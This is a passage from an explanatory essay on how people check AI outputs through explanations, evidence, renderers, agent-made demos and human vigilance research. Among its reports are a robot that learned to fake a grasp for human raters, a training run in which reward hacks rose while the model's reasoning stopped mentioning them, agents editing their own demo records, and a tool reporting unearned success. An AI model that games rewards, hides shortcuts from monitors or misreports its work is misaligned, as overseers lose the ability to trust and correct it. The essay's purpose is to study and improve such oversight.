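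In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. However, software that can detect the crossing could reject the answer outright. In all these studies, every error was also visible on the screen, which ordinary explanations of AI outputs do not guarantee.

### Marketing staff judge an analysis from its description

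In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu tested a more common kind of explanation, a few paragraphs about how an AI analysed some data. Their ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. They judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of data from a hypothetical TV company. A Llama model had written the code and described it in plain language, and the researchers had corrected any descriptions that didn't match it.

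The participants had good reasons to be careful. Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and participants had to restate its methods in their own words. The three who performed best earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 payment.

The ten participants reported 79 flaws, about 41% of which required neither technical nor marketing knowledge to spot. But they didn't find any flaw consistently, and nobody found some serious ones. In one task the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays. When the AI looked for the best marketing budget, it never considered spending more than the company had spent before, and nobody objected.

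Some descriptions also gave people nothing they could judge, and a chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". One description reported that a model for predicting sales had a mean squared error of about 133,936,095. The square root, about 11,600, is roughly the size of a typical error in the units used for sales, but even that means little to someone who doesn't know the company's weekly sales. A chart of predicted and actual sales would have been easier to judge, and some participants asked for something like it.

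In a second survey, 18 other people judged new analyses whose descriptions were split into clearly separated steps. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives that the AI could have chosen. The results for the pricing flaw were:

| Description | People who noticed the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

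Separate steps may have made it easier to see that the AI had tried only one price, while the alternatives, which were often technical, may have distracted people. But a gap as large as 8 of 9 against 5 of 10 would arise by chance about one time in seven. On four of the other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, although the alternatives weren't directly related to those flaws. They may just have prompted people to think harder.

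Every analysis had at least one flaw, so the surveys don't measure a false alarm rate. But people can object to things that are fine. One manager, for example, thought the AI should have used more of the data to test its model than to train it.

### Translating the code back into English

People who can't assess a statistical method may still notice that a program used the wrong column. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes an Excel add-in that could help them catch such errors. The user types a request, OpenAI's Codex turns it into Python code, and the add-in runs the code. The add-in then translates the code back into short English steps, which the user can edit and submit as a new request. The researchers call this *grounded abstraction matching*.

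The add-in translates the code by fixed rules, without an AI model, so the wording is predictable and follows what the code does. The rules have to account for Python counting list items from 0, which makes position 1 the second item. The add-in adds 1 to a position before showing it to the user, and subtracts 1 before sending it back to Codex.

In the researchers' example, a journalist has a table of astronauts with their total hours in space and a list of their missions. She asks for the average mission length. Codex divides the hours by the number of times "STS", the label for space shuttle missions, appears in the list. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, only one of which was a shuttle mission:

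| Calculation | Hours divided by | Average mission length |
|---|---|---|
| What the journalist wanted | 2 missions | 1,653.5 hours |
| What the program did | 1 appearance of "STS" | 3,307 hours |

Acaba's result looks plausible on its own, but the journalist can see a mistake in one of the English steps, which divides the hours by the count of "STS" in the missions column. She replaces that count with the number of commas in the list plus 1, which is a better count of the missions.

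Liu and colleagues also sent the English steps back to Codex to see whether it would write an equivalent program. The new code gave the same output as the original about 85% of the time, both for 126 benchmark requests and for 191 requests from their user study. In the other cases, the steps didn't work reliably as instructions for Codex, though they may still have described the original code correctly.

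In the user study, 12 people used the add-in, which showed them the steps in English, and 12 used a version that encouraged them to break up their request and specify the kind of result they expected. Everyone completed all three tasks. The people who saw the English steps took 33 minutes on average and the others took 28, but the difference wasn't significant. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in the number of attempts they made or in how they rated the version they used.

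The researchers' observations are more favourable. One task was to find how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and the program sometimes counted the games the city had hosted. One participant with little technical background saw "Host City" in the steps and told the system to use the "Winner" column instead. People who saw the steps were also better at recognizing a partly correct answer and building on it.

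These are good signs, but the study didn't measure how often participants caught errors, and 14 of the 24 were at least moderately experienced programmers. The steps also describe one calculation on a table the user can see, which probably makes them easier to judge than the English versions of temporal logic rules that people misjudged in the capture-the-flag studies.

### Checking facts with quotations or with a verdict

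*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) directly compared evidence with reasons, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. Another AI checked each sentence 50 times. In each run, it split the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

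The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and people working alone were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, while the majority of people's answers was right 71.3% of the time. It therefore made sense to leave these sentences to people and find out what kind of help they needed.

Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, worked with different parts of the AI's report or with no help. The table shows how often individuals were right about the 280 sentences:

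| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

The fuller report helped more when the AI was right but made people over-rely on it when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Showing the verdict with the AI's confidence also caused over-reliance, but showing the verdict alone did not significantly increase it.

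The AI's choice of quotations seems to have mattered, because search results without them neither helped nor harmed. Two full reports that argued for opposite verdicts also neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because people ignored so much text. The interface guaranteed that each quotation came from the web page, but not that the page was reliable. A quotation could be accurate and relevant even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, which may be why the quotations did no harm.

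Combining the AI's verdict where it was confident with people's majority answer elsewhere gave 89.3% accuracy when people had no help and 91.3% when they had quotations. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. Practice clearly mattered by the final round, when individuals without help were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. In that round, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full report with a verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Quotations may therefore help beginners most.

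### Several answers, each with its reasons

An AI can also offer several answers and let the person choose. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. People who saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% without help and 37.7% for the AI alone. The gain came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

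*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a worse result. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI was lying and whether an agent's plan was safe. In one condition people saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with its reasons. The most common answer among three people was right 61.7% of the time, about the same as the 62.5% without help. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. People also recognized fewer unsafe plans (81.2% instead of 89.7%), though they did better on the safe ones.

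People in this study often saw the right answer among the candidates. But on the questions about lying, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of those who picked a candidate picked the right one, compared with at least 33% if they had chosen at random. The candidates appeared in random order without any sign of which one Sonnet preferred, so the wrong answer or its reasons must have been more persuasive. Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons don't establish that the help caused the differences between conditions, but the results fit what Jain and colleagues found.

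In APEL, people also choose between candidates, but they see no arguments for any of them, and the students could work out the right result from the data themselves.

### Heat maps that hardly depended on the model

Researchers who study image recognition have learned to be wary of explanations that look right. A *heat map*, also called a saliency map, marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. If a model labels a picture "bird" and the heat map highlights the bird, the model seems to have based its answer on the right part of the image.

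In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They redrew the maps after replacing the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training, with random ones. They also drew maps for models trained on randomly assigned labels. Neither kind of model has learned to recognize birds, so a map that explains the model should change a lot. Some methods produced maps that hardly changed. The researchers compared these methods to edge detection, which traces outlines in an image without using a trained model.

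One method that can mislead people in this way multiplies each pixel's value by its *gradient*, which measures how much the score for "bird" would change if the pixel changed slightly:

map value = pixel value × gradient

Random weights make the gradients meaningless but don't change the pixel values. Suppose a bird's pixels have a value of 0.9, the background's have a value of 0.1, and the random gradients are all about 1 in size. Multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient gives map values of about 0.9 for the bird and 0.1 for the background, so the bird still stands out. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a real example in which a bird's outline stays visible throughout. Maps that use only the gradient change much more.

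According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues examined fully passed their tests. Many methods produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero even for a model that was trained on random labels and did no better than guessing.

Some later methods pass the random-weights test. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that maps become less like the originals as more of the model's layers get random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a large change in the maps for a newer kind of image model. However, passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model. Two of the experiments in Fok and Weld's table used heat maps for image classification, and neither found complementary performance.

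The same kind of test would work for explanations in words. If a program is supposed to leave out employees who are on leave, a tester can delete the step that does this and ask for a new explanation. If the new explanation still mentions that step, it describes the request instead of the program. A translation by fixed rules, like the one in Liu and colleagues' add-in, should pass this test for the operations it covers, but a description written by an AI model might not.

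### Evidence and reasons

People can check evidence against something other than the AI's own account, such as a route against the walls of the maze, a quotation against the claim it is meant to support, or "Host City" against the question they asked. When the AI gives a reason instead, people can often judge only whether it sounds plausible, and a wrong answer can have very plausible reasons.

It helps to ask what a person would see if the output were flawed. The reasons below could stay the same, while the evidence would change:

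| Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "Clients can read only their own notes." | The notes the database returns when Ben asks for all of them |
| "I left out employees who are on leave." | The list of employees, with a column for their status |
| "The model predicts sales well." | Predicted and actual sales for weeks the model had not seen |
| "The robot has time to spare." | A simulated run in which the fire door stays closed until minute 5 |

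Reasons still help people decide what evidence to ask for. For example, an owner who reads that the program excludes people on leave knows to look at the status column.

Evidence has to be easy to check. Few people will go through a list of 5,000 employees, but many may well look at the ten whose status changed last month. For some outputs, such as a forecast of next year's sales, no decisive evidence exists yet. Fok and Weld expect explanations to help less when outcomes depend more on chance.

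## Displays that leave the flaw out

Evidence often reaches people as a table, a diagram or a recording, and the renderer can be wrong too. Even experts' drawing programs sometimes make a flawed output look sound without giving any warning. This is more worrying when the AI that produced the output also produces the display.

### A tree that was not a tree

*Lightweight Diagramming for Lightweight Formal Methods* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes two silent failures in drawings made for Alloy, a tool for designing software. An Alloy user writes rules that describe a system, and Alloy generates small examples that satisfy the rules. If an example looks wrong, the user knows that a rule is missing, but this works only if the drawing shows the flaw.

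One of the failures involves a *binary search tree*, a structure that programs use to keep data in order. Each item in the tree, called a *node*, can have a left child and a right child. People who describe such trees often forget to require that the two children be different nodes. Alloy can then generate an example with only two nodes, in which Node3 is both the left and right child of Node2. An expert's drawing program shows this example as a proper tree, even though it isn't one.

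A program for drawing trees typically starts at the top, then draws the left child below and to the left, and the right child below and to the right. Given this example, it would draw Node3 twice, and the two circles would look like separate children.

The other failure involves the *dining philosophers*, a standard puzzle about sharing. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If the user forgets to require as many forks as philosophers, Alloy can generate an example with five philosophers and six forks. An expert's drawing of this example shows only five forks. Code that draws one fork beside each philosopher would draw five forks however many the data contained.

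Both drawings are based on an assumption that the viewer needs to check. People write tree-drawing code for data they expect to be a tree. If the data is a tree, the drawing is much easier to read than a tangle of boxes and arrows, but the code may still draw a tree when the data isn't one.

Programmers can add checks to a drawing program, but only for mistakes they have thought of. Prasad and colleagues argue that someone who had thought of a mistake would probably have already ruled it out in the description. Their argument is most convincing when the same person writes the description and the drawing code. A drawing program with many users could accumulate checks for mistakes that other people have made.

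Custom drawings can also take a lot of code. In one demonstration, the description of a river-crossing puzzle has 35 lines and the code that draws it has 148, so the drawing code may have more room for error than the description.

### Refusing to draw

Prasad and colleagues built a tool called Cope-and-Drag that reports an error for the faulty tree instead of drawing it. The tool starts from Alloy's generic graph, which has a box for every item and an arrow for every relation. The user adds a few layout rules, such as placing left children below and to the left of their parent, or arranging the items in a circle.

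Cope-and-Drag treats these rules as strict. Before drawing anything, it adds them one at a time to a *constraint solver*, a program that works out whether any layout can satisfy them all. For the faulty tree, let x₂ and x₃ be the horizontal positions of Node2 and Node3, with larger numbers further to the right. Node3 is both a left child and a right child, so the rules require both x₃ < x₂ and x₃ > x₂. No values satisfy both, so Cope-and-Drag shows the user a message that names the conflicting rules.

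Many drawing tools produce a picture even when the instructions can't all be satisfied. Penrose, a language for drawing mathematical diagrams, always tries to produce a picture. When Prasad and colleagues specified that two sets overlapped and also had nothing in common, Penrose drew them without any sign of a problem. The layout library inside Cope-and-Drag would also draw a picture that breaks the rules, so the solver has to run first.

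The six forks don't violate any layout rule, so Cope-and-Drag draws them without an error. It keeps every item from the generic graph unless the user hides some, so the sixth fork appears in the picture. The forks and philosophers have different icons and form a rough circle, which makes the extra fork easier to see, but the viewer still has to notice it.

The error messages would need work before a non-expert could use them. For the faulty tree, the user sees a message that Node3 must be to the left of Node2 and Node2 must be to the left of Node3. "This item is both the left child and the right child" would be clearer. Showing the generic graph below the message would also help, because the user currently gets no picture.

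An error doesn't always mean that the output is flawed. The layout rules themselves may be wrong, for instance if they require the same arrows to point both left and right. Cope-and-Drag detects that mistake before it processes any example, but other rules may contradict each other only for certain data.

### What forty people noticed

Prasad and colleagues recruited 40 people with programming skills through an online platform to test whether their layouts make flaws easier to see. They used a tic-tac-toe board and a human face instead of the tree and the philosophers, because participants had to know what a sound example looks like without training.

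Each person saw one of these as a Cope-and-Drag diagram and the other as a generic graph. For each, they judged a sound example and then a flawed one. The squares of the flawed board didn't form a grid, and the flawed face had an eyebrow level with the eyes.

With Cope-and-Drag, 25 of 35 people (71.43%) recognized the flawed example and correctly explained what was wrong with it, compared with 16 of 37 (43.24%) with the generic graph (p = 0.03). These figures exclude people who said they were unsure, five with Cope-and-Drag and three with the generic graph.

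If the unsure people count as having missed the flaw, the results are 25 of 40 and 16 of 40, or 62.5% and 40%. The same statistical test then gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The better count depends on what unsure people do next, since some would investigate and others would move on to the next example.

The layouts also helped in a separate study that used examples without flaws. Its 38 participants answered questions such as where subway stations were in relation to each other. They answered 62.75% correctly with Cope-and-Drag and 48.04% with the generic graph.

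The generic graph contains all the data, yet most people who gave a definite answer about a flawed example failed to identify the problem. That helps explain why people make custom drawings despite the risk. Prasad and colleagues examined 58 student projects, and 47 included a custom drawing.

The experiment supports using a clear layout, but it didn't test the main safety feature, which is refusing to draw. Both kinds of picture contained the flaw, and nobody saw a drawing that hid it or an error message in place of a drawing. The argument for refusing therefore rests on examples like the tree.

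### Demonstrations made by the agent

The experts who wrote those drawing programs had not produced the faulty examples. Coding agents, however, now often prepare the displays people use to judge the agents' own work.

Google (2025) launched Antigravity, a development tool whose agents produce what Google calls Artifacts, including task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings. These are meant to let a user verify an agent's logic "at a glance" instead of scrolling through a log of its actions. The user can also comment on an Artifact for the agent to act on. According to Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, the agent supplies a plan before it writes code, a list of changes as it works and a walkthrough of the results at the end.

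According to AI Engineer, a version of Google's Gemini model does the clicking and scrolling in these recordings. A model that can interpret images can also look at the result and use it to improve the program. This is useful, but it makes the recording a weaker test, because the agent may have fixed the visible flaws before a person watches it. Any flaws that remain are more likely to be ones the recording doesn't show.

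The programmer Simon Willison built a tool called Showboat for the same purpose. *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built* (Willison, 2026) explains that the agent uses Showboat to build a document one section at a time. The agent can add notes in its own words, screenshots, and commands, which Showboat runs and copies into the document along with their output. A companion tool, Rodney, lets the agent open web pages and click on them.

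This design separates what the agent writes from what the computer records. If the agent gives Showboat a command that fails, Showboat records the failure in the document, though it also has a command for removing the latest section if something goes wrong. The recording program has only 172 lines, so a programmer could read all of it.

The separation isn't complete, because the document is an ordinary text file that the agent can edit. Willison has seen agents edit it directly instead of using Showboat, which means the output in the document might not match what happened. Showboat has a command that reruns everything and checks that nothing has changed, but Willison is not entirely convinced by its design. Any output that includes the time, for instance, will differ on the second run even if nothing is wrong.

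Willison built the tools after concluding that passing automated tests doesn't prove that software works, and doesn't trust a feature without seeing it run. In *14 posts tagged “showboat”*, Willison (2026) advises people never to assume that AI-written code works until a person or a program has run it. This is sensible advice, but a demonstration covers only the part of the program that ran.

### What a recording proves

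How much a demonstration proves depends on who recorded it and who chose what to record. Suppose that a separate tool makes the record and the agent can't change it afterwards:

| What the person receives | What it establishes | What the person still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A command and its output | The command produced this output once | The command tests something that matters |
| A screenshot | The screen looked like this once | The page got into this state in the ordinary way |
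| A browser recording | These clicks led to these pages | Other clicks would work too |
| A written walkthrough | The agent wrote this description | The description is true |

If the agent makes the record itself, the person also has to trust that the record is genuine. Whoever makes the record, the person needs to know that the program shown is the same one they will use, since the agent may have changed the code afterwards.

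A demonstration can mislead even if the agent is honest. Suppose a manager asks for a list of the best-paid employees currently at work. The agent doesn't think of people on leave, so it writes a program that fails to exclude them. It then invents ten employees to demonstrate the program. None of them is on leave, so the list is correct. The program and the demonstration share an assumption, as the faulty tree and the expert's drawing did.

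Demonstrations also need a comparison. Suppose a recording of the physiotherapist's app shows Ben opening the address of one of Ana's treatment notes and getting an empty page. The rule that protects the notes may be working, but the page would also be empty if the note didn't exist or the database was switched off. If the same recording shows Ana opening the same address and reading the note, those explanations become much less likely. The physiotherapist still doesn't know whether Ben could get the note from the database directly, because many security flaws leave the visible pages unchanged.

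The display can also be wrong because of a fault in the tool. *Antigravity bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that Antigravity displayed changes to seven files and reported success without writing the files or properly running the tests. This is one user's unconfirmed account, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Opening the files in a different program would be a quick way to check whether the changes were saved.

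Some displays have no connection to a running program. Willison gave an image model the code changes behind a new Showboat feature and asked for a comic strip that explained it. The model drew six panels about a man on a boat. Willison thought the idea was worth exploring, but the comic wasn't good enough to publish with the release. A comic like this may help someone understand what a feature is meant to do, but it would look the same if the feature didn't work.

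### The robot hand that seemed to hold an object

Displays become less reliable when developers train an AI to get approval from the people who look at them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case from a project with DeepMind, involving a simulated robot. The project used an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person repeatedly watched two short clips of an AI's behaviour and chose the one closer to the goal.

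In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used non-experts' choices between video clips to train AIs on Atari games and simulated robot movement. The method worked well for some tasks that are easy to judge by eye. For example, about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

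In another task, a robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hold its hand in front of the object without touching it, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle.

A flat picture loses depth. A point x to the right of the camera's centre line and z in front of the camera appears at a horizontal position proportional to x/z. Suppose a hand is 10 centimetres to the right and 1 metre in front, and an object is 20 centimetres to the right and 2 metres in front. Both have a ratio of 0.1, so they appear at the same horizontal position even though they are more than a metre apart.

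The camera worked properly, and the robot had no control over it. The picture didn't contain the information people needed, so their mistake wasn't due to carelessness. The training strengthened whatever movements people seemed to prefer, so the robot need not have intended to deceive them.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth. A clearer picture without depth cues would not have helped much.

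Training on human approval can raise people's approval of wrong answers as well as right ones, so developers can't assume a display that worked well before training will work as well afterwards.

### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The reasoning serves as a rendering of how the model reached its answer.

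Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
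| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, but the solutions suggest that shortcuts became more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. This estimate is rough because the 26% refers to features associated with shortcuts, not to a count of them.

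Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty had no access to the reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout that run, which is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

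The same caution makes sense for other displays. If developers reward an agent for recordings that people like, they will probably get more likeable recordings, whether or not the programs improve. They could keep at least one kind of display out of training and use it only for checking. But this protection weakens if they adjust the training until that display looks good too.

### A renderer that the AI cannot change

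The simplest remedy is to have an ordinary program make the display instead of the agent. The program can make the same kind of table or recording for every output, following rules set before the agent started work, so the agent can't choose a format that suits its own output. When people find a fault in the program, they can fix it for every later output, whereas a display that an AI writes for a single occasion hasn't been corrected through earlier use.

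For Showboat, this would mean running the recorder where the agent can't access it and storing the results where the agent can't edit them. The recorder should also log exactly which version of the program it ran. Lean's Comparator tool similarly takes the intended theorem from a trusted file that the proof's author doesn't control.

A renderer can be independent of what it displays and still leave out a flaw. The expert's tree-drawing program was independent of Alloy's faulty example, and the robot had no control over its camera. Someone has to test the renderer on outputs with known flaws to find out what it leaves out.

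A computer can help to produce these flawed outputs. The description of a binary tree in the Cope-and-Drag paper has four main rules:

- All the nodes are connected.
- No node is its own descendant.
- A node's left and right children are different.
- No node has more than one parent.

A tester can delete one rule at a time and have Alloy generate an example that breaks it. If the renderer draws one of these four examples as an ordinary tree, it hides that kind of flaw. If the four kinds were equally common, a viewer using that renderer could catch at most 75% of flaws without guessing. The test covers only rules that someone has written down, so the renderer may have more blind spots than the test finds.

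### Drawings that fail loudly

A renderer should report any output it can't draw properly, because otherwise the viewer can't tell a sound output from one the renderer has misrepresented. Cope-and-Drag does this with layout rules. A more general check is to compare the number of items in the data with the number of marks on the screen.

Comparing the number of items in the drawing with the number in the data would have exposed the flaws in both of the experts' drawings. A tree with separate left and right children needs three circles, but the data had two nodes. The drawing of the philosophers had five forks, but the data had six. This check doesn't depend on knowing what a tree or a dinner table should look like, so it can catch mistakes that the person who made the drawing did not anticipate.

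A display needs exactly one mark for each item. In 44 of the 58 student projects, Prasad and colleagues found clear drawings with at most one mark per item. That limit prevents duplicates, such as the second Node3, but a drawing could still leave out an item, such as the sixth fork.

Some displays have to leave items out because the full set, such as a list of 5,000 employees, is too long to check by eye. They can still show how much is missing, as in "100 of 5,000 employees shown". Similarly, a diagram of a data analysis could put a warning on any step whose effect it can't show. WaitGPT's diagrams instead label such a step "lambda function", which gives a non-expert no reason for concern.

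If a renderer that fails loudly rejects many sound outputs, people lose time and may start to ignore its errors. A renderer that gives a specific reason is easier to tolerate, because the viewer can often decide whether the reason matters. Anyone can act on a message such as "The data contains six forks, but the drawing has room for five."

### A second view

Another view helps if it shows what the original leaves out. A camera at the robot's side would have shown the gap between the hand and the object. The generic graph would work well alongside the expert's drawing of the philosophers because it shows all six forks, though not very clearly.

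Suppose each of two views hides 30% of flaws. If they hide flaws independently, only 9% of flaws (0.3 × 0.3) will be hidden in both. But if the two views rest on the same assumption, they may hide exactly the same flaws, in which case the second view adds nothing. For example, two recordings made with the same ten employees, none of whom is on leave, will both fail to show what happens to people on leave.

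Views should therefore draw on different sources of information. Google's analysis, for example, compared the model's written reasoning with features of its solutions. The reasoning alone would have given the wrong impression, but the two measures disagreed, which revealed the problem.

Different views can also suit different questions. Prasad and colleagues suggest that someone studying a computer network might use a ring to see how the computers connect, a hierarchy to see their ranks, and groups to see who has which permissions. They don't treat any of these as the correct view.

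Each added view takes up more of the viewer's limited attention. Where two views give counts of the same things, a computer can compare them and show the viewer only the disagreements, such as five forks in one view and six in the other.

### Inputs that the agent did not choose

An agent that prepares a demonstration will usually end up with one that works. If the program fails in 30% of ordinary uses, one successful demonstration is weak evidence, because the agent can show one of the other 70%. If the viewer instead picks five ordinary uses at random after the agent has finished, the chance that all five work is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the viewer will see at least one failure about 83% of the time.

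The five uses should be chosen after the program is built, because an agent that knows them in advance may make sure that those work and overlook the rest. This can happen without bad intent, since it's natural to build a program around the examples in the request.

Viewers are not always good at choosing inputs. When people tried to teach a computer list operations, many gave examples that also fit a wrong rule, and randomly generated examples were often better. But viewers can use knowledge of their own situation, which a random generator lacks. The manager knows that Lind is on leave and can ask what the program does with Lind's salary.

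Combining the two makes sense. The viewer names a few real cases, a separate program adds unusual and random ones, and a recorder that the agent can't alter runs them all. In a simulation, the viewer should also be able to choose the point of view. A person who could have turned the robot's camera would have seen the gap within seconds, without knowing how the robot worked.

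## Flaws that are on the screen but go unnoticed

Viewers can miss a flaw even when a faithful rendering puts it on the screen. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant who was ordering a pizza through a web agent added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it. The interface also displayed the agent's browser, where the cart held only two.

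*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as *signal detection*, in which a person looks for signs of a problem and decides whether there is one. Psychologists have studied such tasks for decades, often with airport baggage and medical scans.

### Rare flaws

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with pictures somewhat like those baggage screeners see. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

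Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment, in which 20 people looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Each display held 3 to 18 objects, and people could look for as long as they liked before answering "present" or "absent". Half of the participants could not change their answers, and they got these results:

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity |
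|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 |

Sensitivity measures how well people can tell displays with a tool from displays without one. Fleck and Mitroff don't report it, but it follows from their averages:

sensitivity = z(1 − miss rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity hardly changed, so people were still about as good at telling the displays apart. They became less willing to answer "present", which increased misses and reduced false alarms.

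In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analysed 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "absent", with no significant change in sensitivity. The average may overstate this shift, because small studies tended to report larger ones and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data. Rarity isn't the only reason people lean towards approval, since people who judged temporal-logic rules did so even though half of the rules were invalid.

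Professionals also miss visible flaws. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a study that added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session and missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during ordinary screening were found by all six.

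The later session also differed in that the radiologists knew it was a study and no patient depended on the result. But Evans and colleagues reasonably point out that people should be more careful with real patients.

People are also more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, examined millions of searches. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So even if an AI produces flawed programs fairly often, people may miss a particular kind of flaw that is rare, such as a sales total that leaves out refunds.

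People may also stop paying attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Similarly, one of the 12 regular AI users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described becoming "mindless" once the AI seemed to be doing a good job. Another said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

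### Flaws that nobody was looking for

People can also overlook something large and unexpected because they are concentrating on something else. This is called *inattentional blindness*. In the best-known medical example, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules (small growths) in five sets of lung scans. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule.

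*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that 20 of the 24 radiologists and all 25 people without medical training missed the gorilla. More than half of the radiologists who missed it had looked directly at it.

In a later online survey, only 34 of 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray, though others may have seen it and not mentioned it. Real medical problems also go unnoticed. In another study, 33 of 50 radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass, and 15 failed to report swollen lymph nodes.

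Hults and colleagues criticize many of these studies. Some included several surprises, so participants who noticed the first may have started looking for more. Others didn't define what counted as noticing. These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but patients can still be harmed when a tumour goes unreported.

Displays that help with one task can make other things harder to notice. In one experiment, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a patient that contained a stray screw and an optic nerve in a dangerous position. The 15 whose display drew the outlines of internal structures over the camera picture steered more accurately, but only one of them noticed either problem, compared with 12 of the 17 who had the ordinary picture. A later study, in which 73 surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation, found no such difference, perhaps because the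 participants didn't have to handle any equipment.

Coloured boxes and highlighted changes may have a similar effect on people who review AI outputs. A porter who is watching whether the hospital robot arrives on time may not notice that it leaves the medicine unattended in a corridor. Hults and colleagues suggest another review by someone with different expectations or goals. For the robot, one person could watch the clock while another watches only the medicine.

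### Scans, apps and code

Flaws in an app are probably harder to find than nodules on a scan. A radiologist knows roughly what a nodule looks like, while someone judging an app often doesn't know what a flaw would look like and may have to click through several pages before it appears. But people also know a lot about their own work, so a physiotherapist would probably notice one client's notes under another's name.

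The number of decisions matters too. Fleck and Mitroff's participants judged 1,400 displays, taking less than three seconds each on average. A teacher who tries out one coin program is in a very different position, but an engineer who approves a hundred changes from coding agents every day is much closer to a baggage screener.

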